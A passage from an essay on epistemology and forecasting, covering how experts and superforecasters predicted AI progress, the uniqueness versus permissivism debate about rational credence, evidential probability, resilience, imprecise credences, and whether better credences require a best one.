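The two groups did differ in accuracy on some subjects. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such measures of AI progress, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that experts also did better over the 18 months to October 2026, although they still expected AI to progress too slowly. But the experts were further off about the price of hydrogen made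 with renewable electricity. They predicted $3.50 per kilogram for 2024 and the superforecasters $4.50, while the actual price was $7.50.

These results are some evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better. But the four AI results are not independent, since fast progress in general would make all of them more likely. And someone can be right about how fast AI will improve but wrong about whether it will cause a catastrophe.

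Nobody yet knows how quickly forecasting skill fades as questions become less like those on which forecasters proved it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) raises this problem for AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. One kind of question unlike these is the conditional question, such as how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash. Only one of the two results will occur, so nobody can directly observe the difference between them.

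More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, which will show whether people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over eight. Until then, anyone choosing between 6% and 1% has to compare the evidence and reasoning behind each.

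## Ranking beliefs before the outcome is known, and whether one belief is best

Nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known, which is too late to help anyone decide what to believe. But people who believe in a spectrum of probability think some credences are better than others even before then, so they need a way to rank two coherent people's credences without knowing the outcome.

Asking the two people which belief is better doesn't help, because each expects their own to score better. The forecasters who looked at the same charts gave rain a 70% and a 55% probability. The first expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 for her own forecast and 0.2325 for her colleague's. He expects 0.2475 for his own and 0.27 for hers. Each expects the other's forecast to do worse by 0.0225, the square of the difference between their probabilities. Under any other strictly proper score, each would still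 expect their own forecast to do better.

People can still think that someone else's credence is better than theirs. In the debate *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?* (Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield, 2023), Miriam Schoenfield distinguishes specifying a credence by its number from specifying it by a description, such as "Joe's credences". Ruth, who gives a 40% probability of rain every day, expects a forecast of 30% or 50% to do worse than her own. But if she knows Sam's record, she expects "whatever Sam says tomorrow" to have an average penalty of 0.08, compared with 0.24 for her own forecast. She can rank his credence above hers before she hears it. If he then says 80%, she can adopt that number and will then expect it to do better than any other.

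Ruth has a reason to prefer Sam's forecasts, because he can tell wet days from dry ones and she can't. The forecasters with the same charts don't differ in this way.

### One rational credence or several

*Uniqueness* is the claim that a body of evidence allows only one rational attitude to a proposition. *Permissivism* is the claim that it sometimes allows several. If uniqueness is true and the two forecasters disagree despite having exactly the same evidence, at least one of them has responded to it wrongly. Under permissivism, both may be rational.

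Permissivists often start from examples. The philosopher Gideon Rosen wrote that jurors can disagree about a difficult case, and palaeontologists about what killed the dinosaurs, without anyone being unreasonable. Alvin Goldman pointed out that two people rarely share all their evidence, because each has a lifetime of different experiences. *Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) replies that if such differences mattered, we could rarely say who was better informed. A philosopher who had visited many grocery stores in Ohio might then have as much relevant evidence about dinosaurs as a palaeontologist.

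The examples may show less than they seem to. Smith (2023), in *Permissivism*, reports Nathan Ballantyne's suggestion that we are really judging the jurors to be reasonable people in general, and reasonable people sometimes form unreasonable beliefs.

Permissivists also argue that uniqueness requires too much precision. Smith asks whether there is only one rational credence that a flock of crows is within a kilometre of here. If there is, perhaps 0.31 is rational and 0.32 is not. Carnap looked for rules that would produce such numbers, but his rules still had a free parameter. Many defenders of uniqueness accept that nobody can derive the numbers, but think permissivism has worse problems.

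Reason might also constrain how people rank beliefs without fixing the exact probability of each. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan discuss scientists who are choosing a curve to fit some data and agree that simpler curves deserve higher priors. One reasonable rule gives a straight line a prior of 0.5 and the next simplest curve 0.25, while another gives them 0.63 and 0.23. Scientists who used different rules would rank the curves in the same order but disagree about how probable each one is.

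### White's pills

Roger White started the current debate with *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). His main objection to permissivism is that it makes beliefs arbitrary. Suppose the evidence in a trial would allow a juror to rationally believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She could study the evidence, or she could randomly take one of two pills, one of which would make her believe he is guilty and the other that he is innocent. The pill then seems as good a way of reaching the truth as carefully studying the evidence, which is absurd.

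Schoenfield replies that what is rational for a person depends on the evidence and on her *epistemic standards*, the ways of weighing evidence that she expects to lead to the truth. For a Bayesian, these standards are priors. A pill that changed the juror's belief but not her standards might leave her with a belief that is irrational by those standards. A pill that also changed her standards would replace them with ones she now trusts less. Either way, she has a reason to study the evidence instead of taking the pill.

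White could ask Schoenfield why she trusts her own standards more than others that she admits are just as rational. Schoenfield answers that she has no independent reason, but that defenders of uniqueness have no independent reason to trust their standards either. This seems right, but astrologers also trust their own standards, and Schoenfield doesn't think all standards are reasonable, so she needs some other way to exclude theirs. Her reply also explains only why each forecaster may keep their own number, and gives an outsider no reason to prefer one number over another.

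Thomas Kelly offers a different explanation of how people can rationally disagree. According to Smith, Kelly starts from William James's observation that we want both to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false, and that these goals can conflict. If a true belief is worth 1, a false belief −*w* and suspending judgement 0, someone with a credence of *p* should believe a claim when *p* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). That threshold is 67% for someone whose *w* is 2, and 80% for someone whose *w* is 4. If both have a credence of 70%, the first should believe the claim and the second should suspend judgement.

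These two people disagree about what to believe but have the same credence, so the argument doesn't yet help the forecasters. Richard Pettigrew extends it by letting people's attitudes to risk influence their priors. Suppose someone has to choose a starting credence on a yes-or-no question with no evidence. A very cautious person who considers only the worst case will choose 50%, which guarantees a Brier penalty of 0.25. Someone who gives the best case a weight of 70% and the worst case 30% will choose either 70% or 30%, which are equally good by that standard. White could fairly object that choosing between those two numbers is as arbitrary as choosing between his pills.

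### Why anyone should want to be rational

Horowitz (2013), in *Immoderately rational*, imagines giving a little brother a spa treatment that alters his brain so that he will always believe what his evidence supports. This sounds like an improvement, and Horowitz challenges permissivists to explain why.

Defenders of uniqueness can say that the brother will get the one credence that the evidence supports, which a rational person would expect to be the most accurate. Permissivists have more difficulty, because on their view you might expect your brother to be more accurate with an irrational credence than with a rational one. Suppose the charts allow any credence in rain from 50% to 80%, and yours is 55%. The treatment might give your brother a rational credence of 80%, and you would expect his penalty to be 0.0625 higher than yours. If he had an irrational credence of 45%, you would expect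 his penalty to be only 0.01 higher.

*How permissive is rationality?* (2021) discusses this problem for moderate permissivists, who allow some coherent credences but not others. Extreme permissivists allow all coherent credences, and can say that rationality is valuable because, for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate whatever happens. In *What Is the Value of Rationality?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that people who judge credences by their accuracy are especially well placed to answer Horowitz. On his approach, credences are rational if someone with a reasonable attitude to risk could choose them as a means to accuracy. This explains why each person values their own choice, but it explains less well why they should want their brother to make a different one.

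*Permissivism and the Value of Rationality* (Schoenfield, 2019) turns the challenge against uniqueness with an imagined village whose people already form beliefs in ways they expect to be accurate. They avoid contradictions, trust experts and match their credences to known chances, but these habits often leave a range of credences open. A missionary offers them pills that would give them the one rational credence in that range. The village chief asks why that credence should be more accurate than the others.

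The missionary says that perfectly rational people expect their own credences to be the most accurate. The chief replies that such people may not know that their credences are the rational ones. Someone with a credence of 0.6 might suspect that the rational credence is 0.55 or 0.65. She expects 0.6 to be the most accurate, but she need not expect the same of "the rational credence", whatever it is. The distinction between numbers and descriptions that allowed Ruth to trust Sam is therefore a problem for uniqueness.

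In the debate with Schoenfield, Sophie Horowitz and Sinan Dogramaci argue that calling a belief rational is a way of recommending it to others. If everyone responds to evidence the same way, people can rely on what strangers tell them without checking the strangers' evidence or past accuracy. Someone who recommends both a 40% and a 60% forecast on the same evidence undermines this arrangement.

Their argument supports having common standards, but doesn't show which standards to have. The same problem arose for Gillies's business partners, who could avoid a guaranteed loss by agreeing on any number. If everyone in a village overreacted to dark clouds, they would also have common standards, and would trust one another's bad forecasts. Horowitz and Dogramaci also admit that they often don't know which credence is rational. So even if uniqueness is true, it may not help us choose between 70%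 and 55%.

### Recent arguments for permissivism

Jackson (2026), in *The Case for Epistemic Options*, argues that a single person with the same evidence can often rationally believe a claim, disbelieve it or withhold judgement. One of her examples is an investor considering a startup. The company is growing fast and has a strong team, but the market is crowded, there are no profits yet, and the investor's advisers disagree. Jackson thinks the investor could rationally believe that the company will succeed, believe that it will fail, or do neither.

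She expects such cases wherever the evidence is complex and of very different kinds, because there may be no clear way to combine statistics, expert opinions and impressions of people's characters. Several explanations may also fit the evidence equally well. She says earlier arguments covered fewer situations. In one, by Blake Roeber, someone walking towards a distant road sign briefly reaches a point where the evidence supports believing that it says "Exit 31" exactly as well as it supports withholding judgement.

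Jackson's examples show how hard it can be to weigh evidence, but a defender of uniqueness could say that the investor should withhold judgement. Her examples also concern belief, not credence. It is harder to accept that the investor could rationally choose either a credence of 20% or one of 80%, especially just before deciding how much money to invest.

### Timothy Williamson's evidential probability

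Defenders of uniqueness can appeal to Timothy Williamson's view, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), that evidence supports hypotheses to an objective degree. He starts with a probability function P that measures, roughly, how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation. The *evidential probability* of a hypothesis *h* is P(*h* | *e*), where *e* is everything the person knows.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, geological data indicate that California will probably have a major earthquake this decade. A geologist who knows the data but is foolishly relaxed about them may have a low credence in an earthquake, even though its evidential probability for her is high. If such probabilities exist, we could call one credence better than another because it is closer to the evidential probability.

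Joyce, who argued for coherence on the basis of accuracy, doubted that hypotheses have any definite plausibility before all evidence. The cube factory gives his doubt some support, because it is hard to see why the initial plausibility of a small cube would be 1/2 instead of 1/8. Williamson's defenders can reply that people could tell hot from cold long before they had thermometers. But the makers of early thermometers could compare them with one another and with freezing water, and nobody has a similar test for initial plausibility.

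Williamson's account is also hard to apply. He holds that people don't always know what they know, so they can be wrong about their own evidence. Evidential probability might make one forecaster's number better than the other's without anyone being able to tell which.

### What people can check in advance

People who don't know the ideal number can still have reasons to trust one credence more than another. Poisson advised siding with someone who knows everything the other person knows and more. Scores support this advice, since coherent people who can look at extra evidence for free and will use it correctly never expect a worse score from looking. But an expected score is only an average, and extra evidence can still mislead, as Clara's glimpse of the coin might.

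Poisson's advice also doesn't apply when each person knows something the other doesn't. A meteorologist may have better charts, while a farmer knows how clouds behave in the valley. Someone with more information may also be too ready to believe it. Caticha thinks that accepting information takes judgement, and admits that this raises the question of which judgements are sound.

A track record helps if the new question is like the old ones. Sam's record is a good reason to trust him about tomorrow's rain but a poor one for trusting him about an election. Deciding which questions are similar enough is another version of the reference class problem. In the tournament on existential risk, short-term accuracy barely helped to choose between long-term estimates.

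We can also defer to a better-informed person by adopting a credence of *x* when we learn that theirs is *x*. This rule resembles the Principal Principle, with an expert's credence in place of the chance. It is harder to apply with more than one expert. Suppose you and two doctors all started with a credence of 50% that you have an infection, and each doctor now says 70%. If they read the same scan, your credence should probably be 70% too. But if they ran two independent tests, each test multiplied the odds by 7/3, so the two together should raise your credence to about 84%.

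Some philosophers have used a principle of deference to argue against permissivism. If we should adopt any credence that we know to be rational, and both 55% and 70% are rational, we should adopt both, which is impossible. Pettigrew replies that this version of the principle is false. We can defer to people because they are better informed without deferring to every rational person who has the same evidence as we do.

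### How easily a probability would change

Two people can have the same credence with very different support for it. Olive knows that a coin is fair. Paul knows nothing about the coin and spreads his credence evenly over every possible bias. Both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss.

| Results so far | Olive's credence in heads | Paul's credence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
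| 1 head | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 10 heads | 1/2 | 11/12 |
| 5 heads and 5 tails | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Neither has made a mistake. If Olive knows that the coin is fair, she should ignore even ten heads in a row, and Paul has followed Bayes' rule. Their scores on the first toss are the same. But after ten tosses of a fair coin, Paul's probability will often have moved away from 1/2 by chance, so his average Brier penalty on the eleventh toss is 0.267, compared with 0.25 for Olive.

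Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its *weight*. He wrote in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but that either way it gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". Five heads and five tails leave Paul's credence at 1/2 but give it more weight. Ten more heads would then raise it only to 0.73. Keynes was unsure how important weight was.

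The American philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a related measure, *resilience*. It is 1 minus the largest change that any evidence on a chosen list could make to a probability. If the list contains the possible results of the next ten tosses, Olive's 1/2 has a resilience of 1. Paul's has a resilience of 0.58 at first, because ten heads would raise his credence by 5/12. After five heads and five tails, his resilience rises to 0.77.

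Skyrms used resilience to explain why some credences seem like facts about the world. A physicist's 0.0004 for the radium atom is far more resilient than most people's credences about an election. People who believe in a spectrum can measure resilience, since it comes in degrees and doesn't have to be partly mental and partly physical. But someone has to choose the list of evidence. If the list included a look at the coin after it landed, Olive's credence would be no more resilient than Paul's.

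A credence can also be resilient because its owner is stubborn. Noah's 1/2 for the drawing pin was as resilient as Olive's for the coin, but he had no good evidence for it. So resilience counts in favour of a credence only if it comes from evidence. Resilience is also a better guide to what to do next than to which number is right. For example, watching some tosses before a large bet would help Paul but not Olive.

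### Using a range instead of one number

Some philosophers think that a single number misrepresents Paul's ignorance. They would represent his opinion with a set of probability functions, which together might give heads every probability in some range. Olive's credence would still be 1/2. Smith explains that defenders of uniqueness can also use ranges to answer the complaint about precision, by saying that weak evidence makes one particular range rational. They would then have to explain why that range ends at, say, 0.6 rather than 0.61.

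Someone who uses a range of probabilities must still judge how quickly to learn. Suppose Paul's set contains every Beta prior whose two parameters add up to 2. His range for heads runs from 0 to 1 before any tosses, and from 0.83 to 1 after ten heads. If the parameters add up to 10 instead, the range after ten heads is 0.5 to 1. If he refuses to choose a total and includes every Beta prior, his range is still 0 to 1 after ten heads, and he has learned nothing. The total has the same effect as Carnap's λ.

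The main objection is that ranges don't seem to help people be accurate. In her 2019 paper, Schoenfield considers someone whose credence in a claim is the whole range between 0 and 1. The range is symmetrical, so it should be equally accurate whether the claim is true or false. A precise credence of 0.5 has a Brier penalty of 0.25 in either case. If the range had a lower penalty, it would be more accurate than 0.5 whether the claim was true or false, even though 0.5 is coherent. If no coherent credence can be outdone in this way, the range must be no more accurate than 0.5, and someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the range.

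Horowitz and colleagues discuss an odd consequence of this. Someone with a range from 0.4 to 0.7 may think that the range and 0.6 are equally acceptable, and switch to 0.6 "just for fun". She will then expect 0.6 to do better than any other credence. She has gone from thinking several credences were acceptable to thinking only one is, without learning anything about the question.

Ranges can also lead to bad decisions. In an example from Adam Elga, one bet wins $15 if a claim is true and loses $10 if it is false, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But for someone whose range runs from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet loses money on average at some probability in the range, so they may turn both down. A more careful rule for choosing would avoid this, but the range doesn't supply one.

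A range is a reasonable way to show how little evidence someone has, and defenders can say that accuracy isn't the only purpose of a credence. But Paul can also show how little evidence he has by stating his full prior over the coin's bias, which lets him calculate exactly how he will respond to each toss.

### Whether "better" needs a "best"

Permissivists can say that some credences are better than others even if none is best, just as seven is larger than five although there is no largest number. Whether one credence is best depends on what "better" means, and an election shows how three possible meanings differ.

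Wendy and Xavier have read the same polls, which put the opposition slightly ahead. Wendy allows for errors as large as those in the last 20 elections and gives the opposition a 60% chance of winning. Xavier thinks polling has improved, so he uses only the last five elections and says 75%. Yusuf, who supports the opposition and hasn't looked at any polls, says 95%.

One possibility is that better credences are closer to an ideal. Caticha defines true statements as those that ideally rational people would fully believe under ideal conditions. He compares this ideal to a frictionless plane, which is useful to physicists although nobody can build one. We could define an ideal credence similarly, but we would have to decide what the ideal conditions include. If they include all possible evidence, ideal reasoners will know who won, and their credence will be 1 or 0. Yusuf will then be closest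 to the ideal if the opposition wins, even though he ignored the evidence. If ideal reasoners have only the polls that Wendy and Xavier have read, we need uniqueness to be sure they would all agree. Even then, nobody knows whether their credence would be nearer to 60% or 75%.

Another possibility is a *partial ordering*, in which some pairs of credences have no ranking. We might call one credence better than another if it does at least as well by every relevant standard, such as use of evidence and past accuracy, and better by at least one. If Wendy and Xavier have forecast elections at least as well as Yusuf has, both of their credences are better than his. But Wendy's credence need not be better or worse than Xavier's, because she draws on more elections and he draws on more relevant ones.

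Their credences needn't be equally good either. *In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism* (2026) applies the small-improvement argument to the virtues of theories, and a version of it works here. Suppose Wendy corrects a small error in her data and moves to 61%. Her new credence is better than her old one. If the old one and Xavier's were equally good, the new one would be better than his. But correcting a small error doesn't seem enough to settle whether 20 elections are a better guide than five. In that case, her old credence and Xavier's weren't equally good, and had no ranking.

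Strictly proper scores also provide a partial ordering, since they all rank Sam above Ruth but differ on how to rank Una and Victor. Before an election, however, people have to choose the standards themselves. If Yusuf could add loyalty to his party as a standard, his credence would no longer rank below the others. Excluding loyalty is easy to defend, since party loyalty doesn't help anyone predict who will win.

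Caticha's own standard is practical success in dealing with the world. Suppose the opposition has promised new laws, and a company can spend £2 million on preparations that would save it £3 million if the opposition won. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of a win is above two-thirds, so the company should prepare if it trusts Xavier but not if it trusts Wendy. If preparing cost only £1 million, the threshold would be one-third, and the company should prepare whichever of them it trusted.

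The result of this one election can't show whose credence was better in Caticha's sense. If the opposition wins, the company would have done just as well by trusting Yusuf. But before the election, the company can test Wendy's and Xavier's methods on elections in other countries to see which would have led to better decisions. The result would be a reason to prefer one of them, although someone would have to judge whether polls in those countries go wrong in similar ways.

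Caticha's rule for revising beliefs gives each candidate a number, so one can compare any two. But the numbers depend on a prior and on what information someone has accepted, and Wendy and Xavier disagree about how much old elections reveal about today's polls. Caticha expects better criteria of rationality to lead to better scientific theories, which will suggest further improvements to the criteria. Wendy and Xavier could improve their methods in a similar way after each election without finding out what the best credence would have been for the current one.
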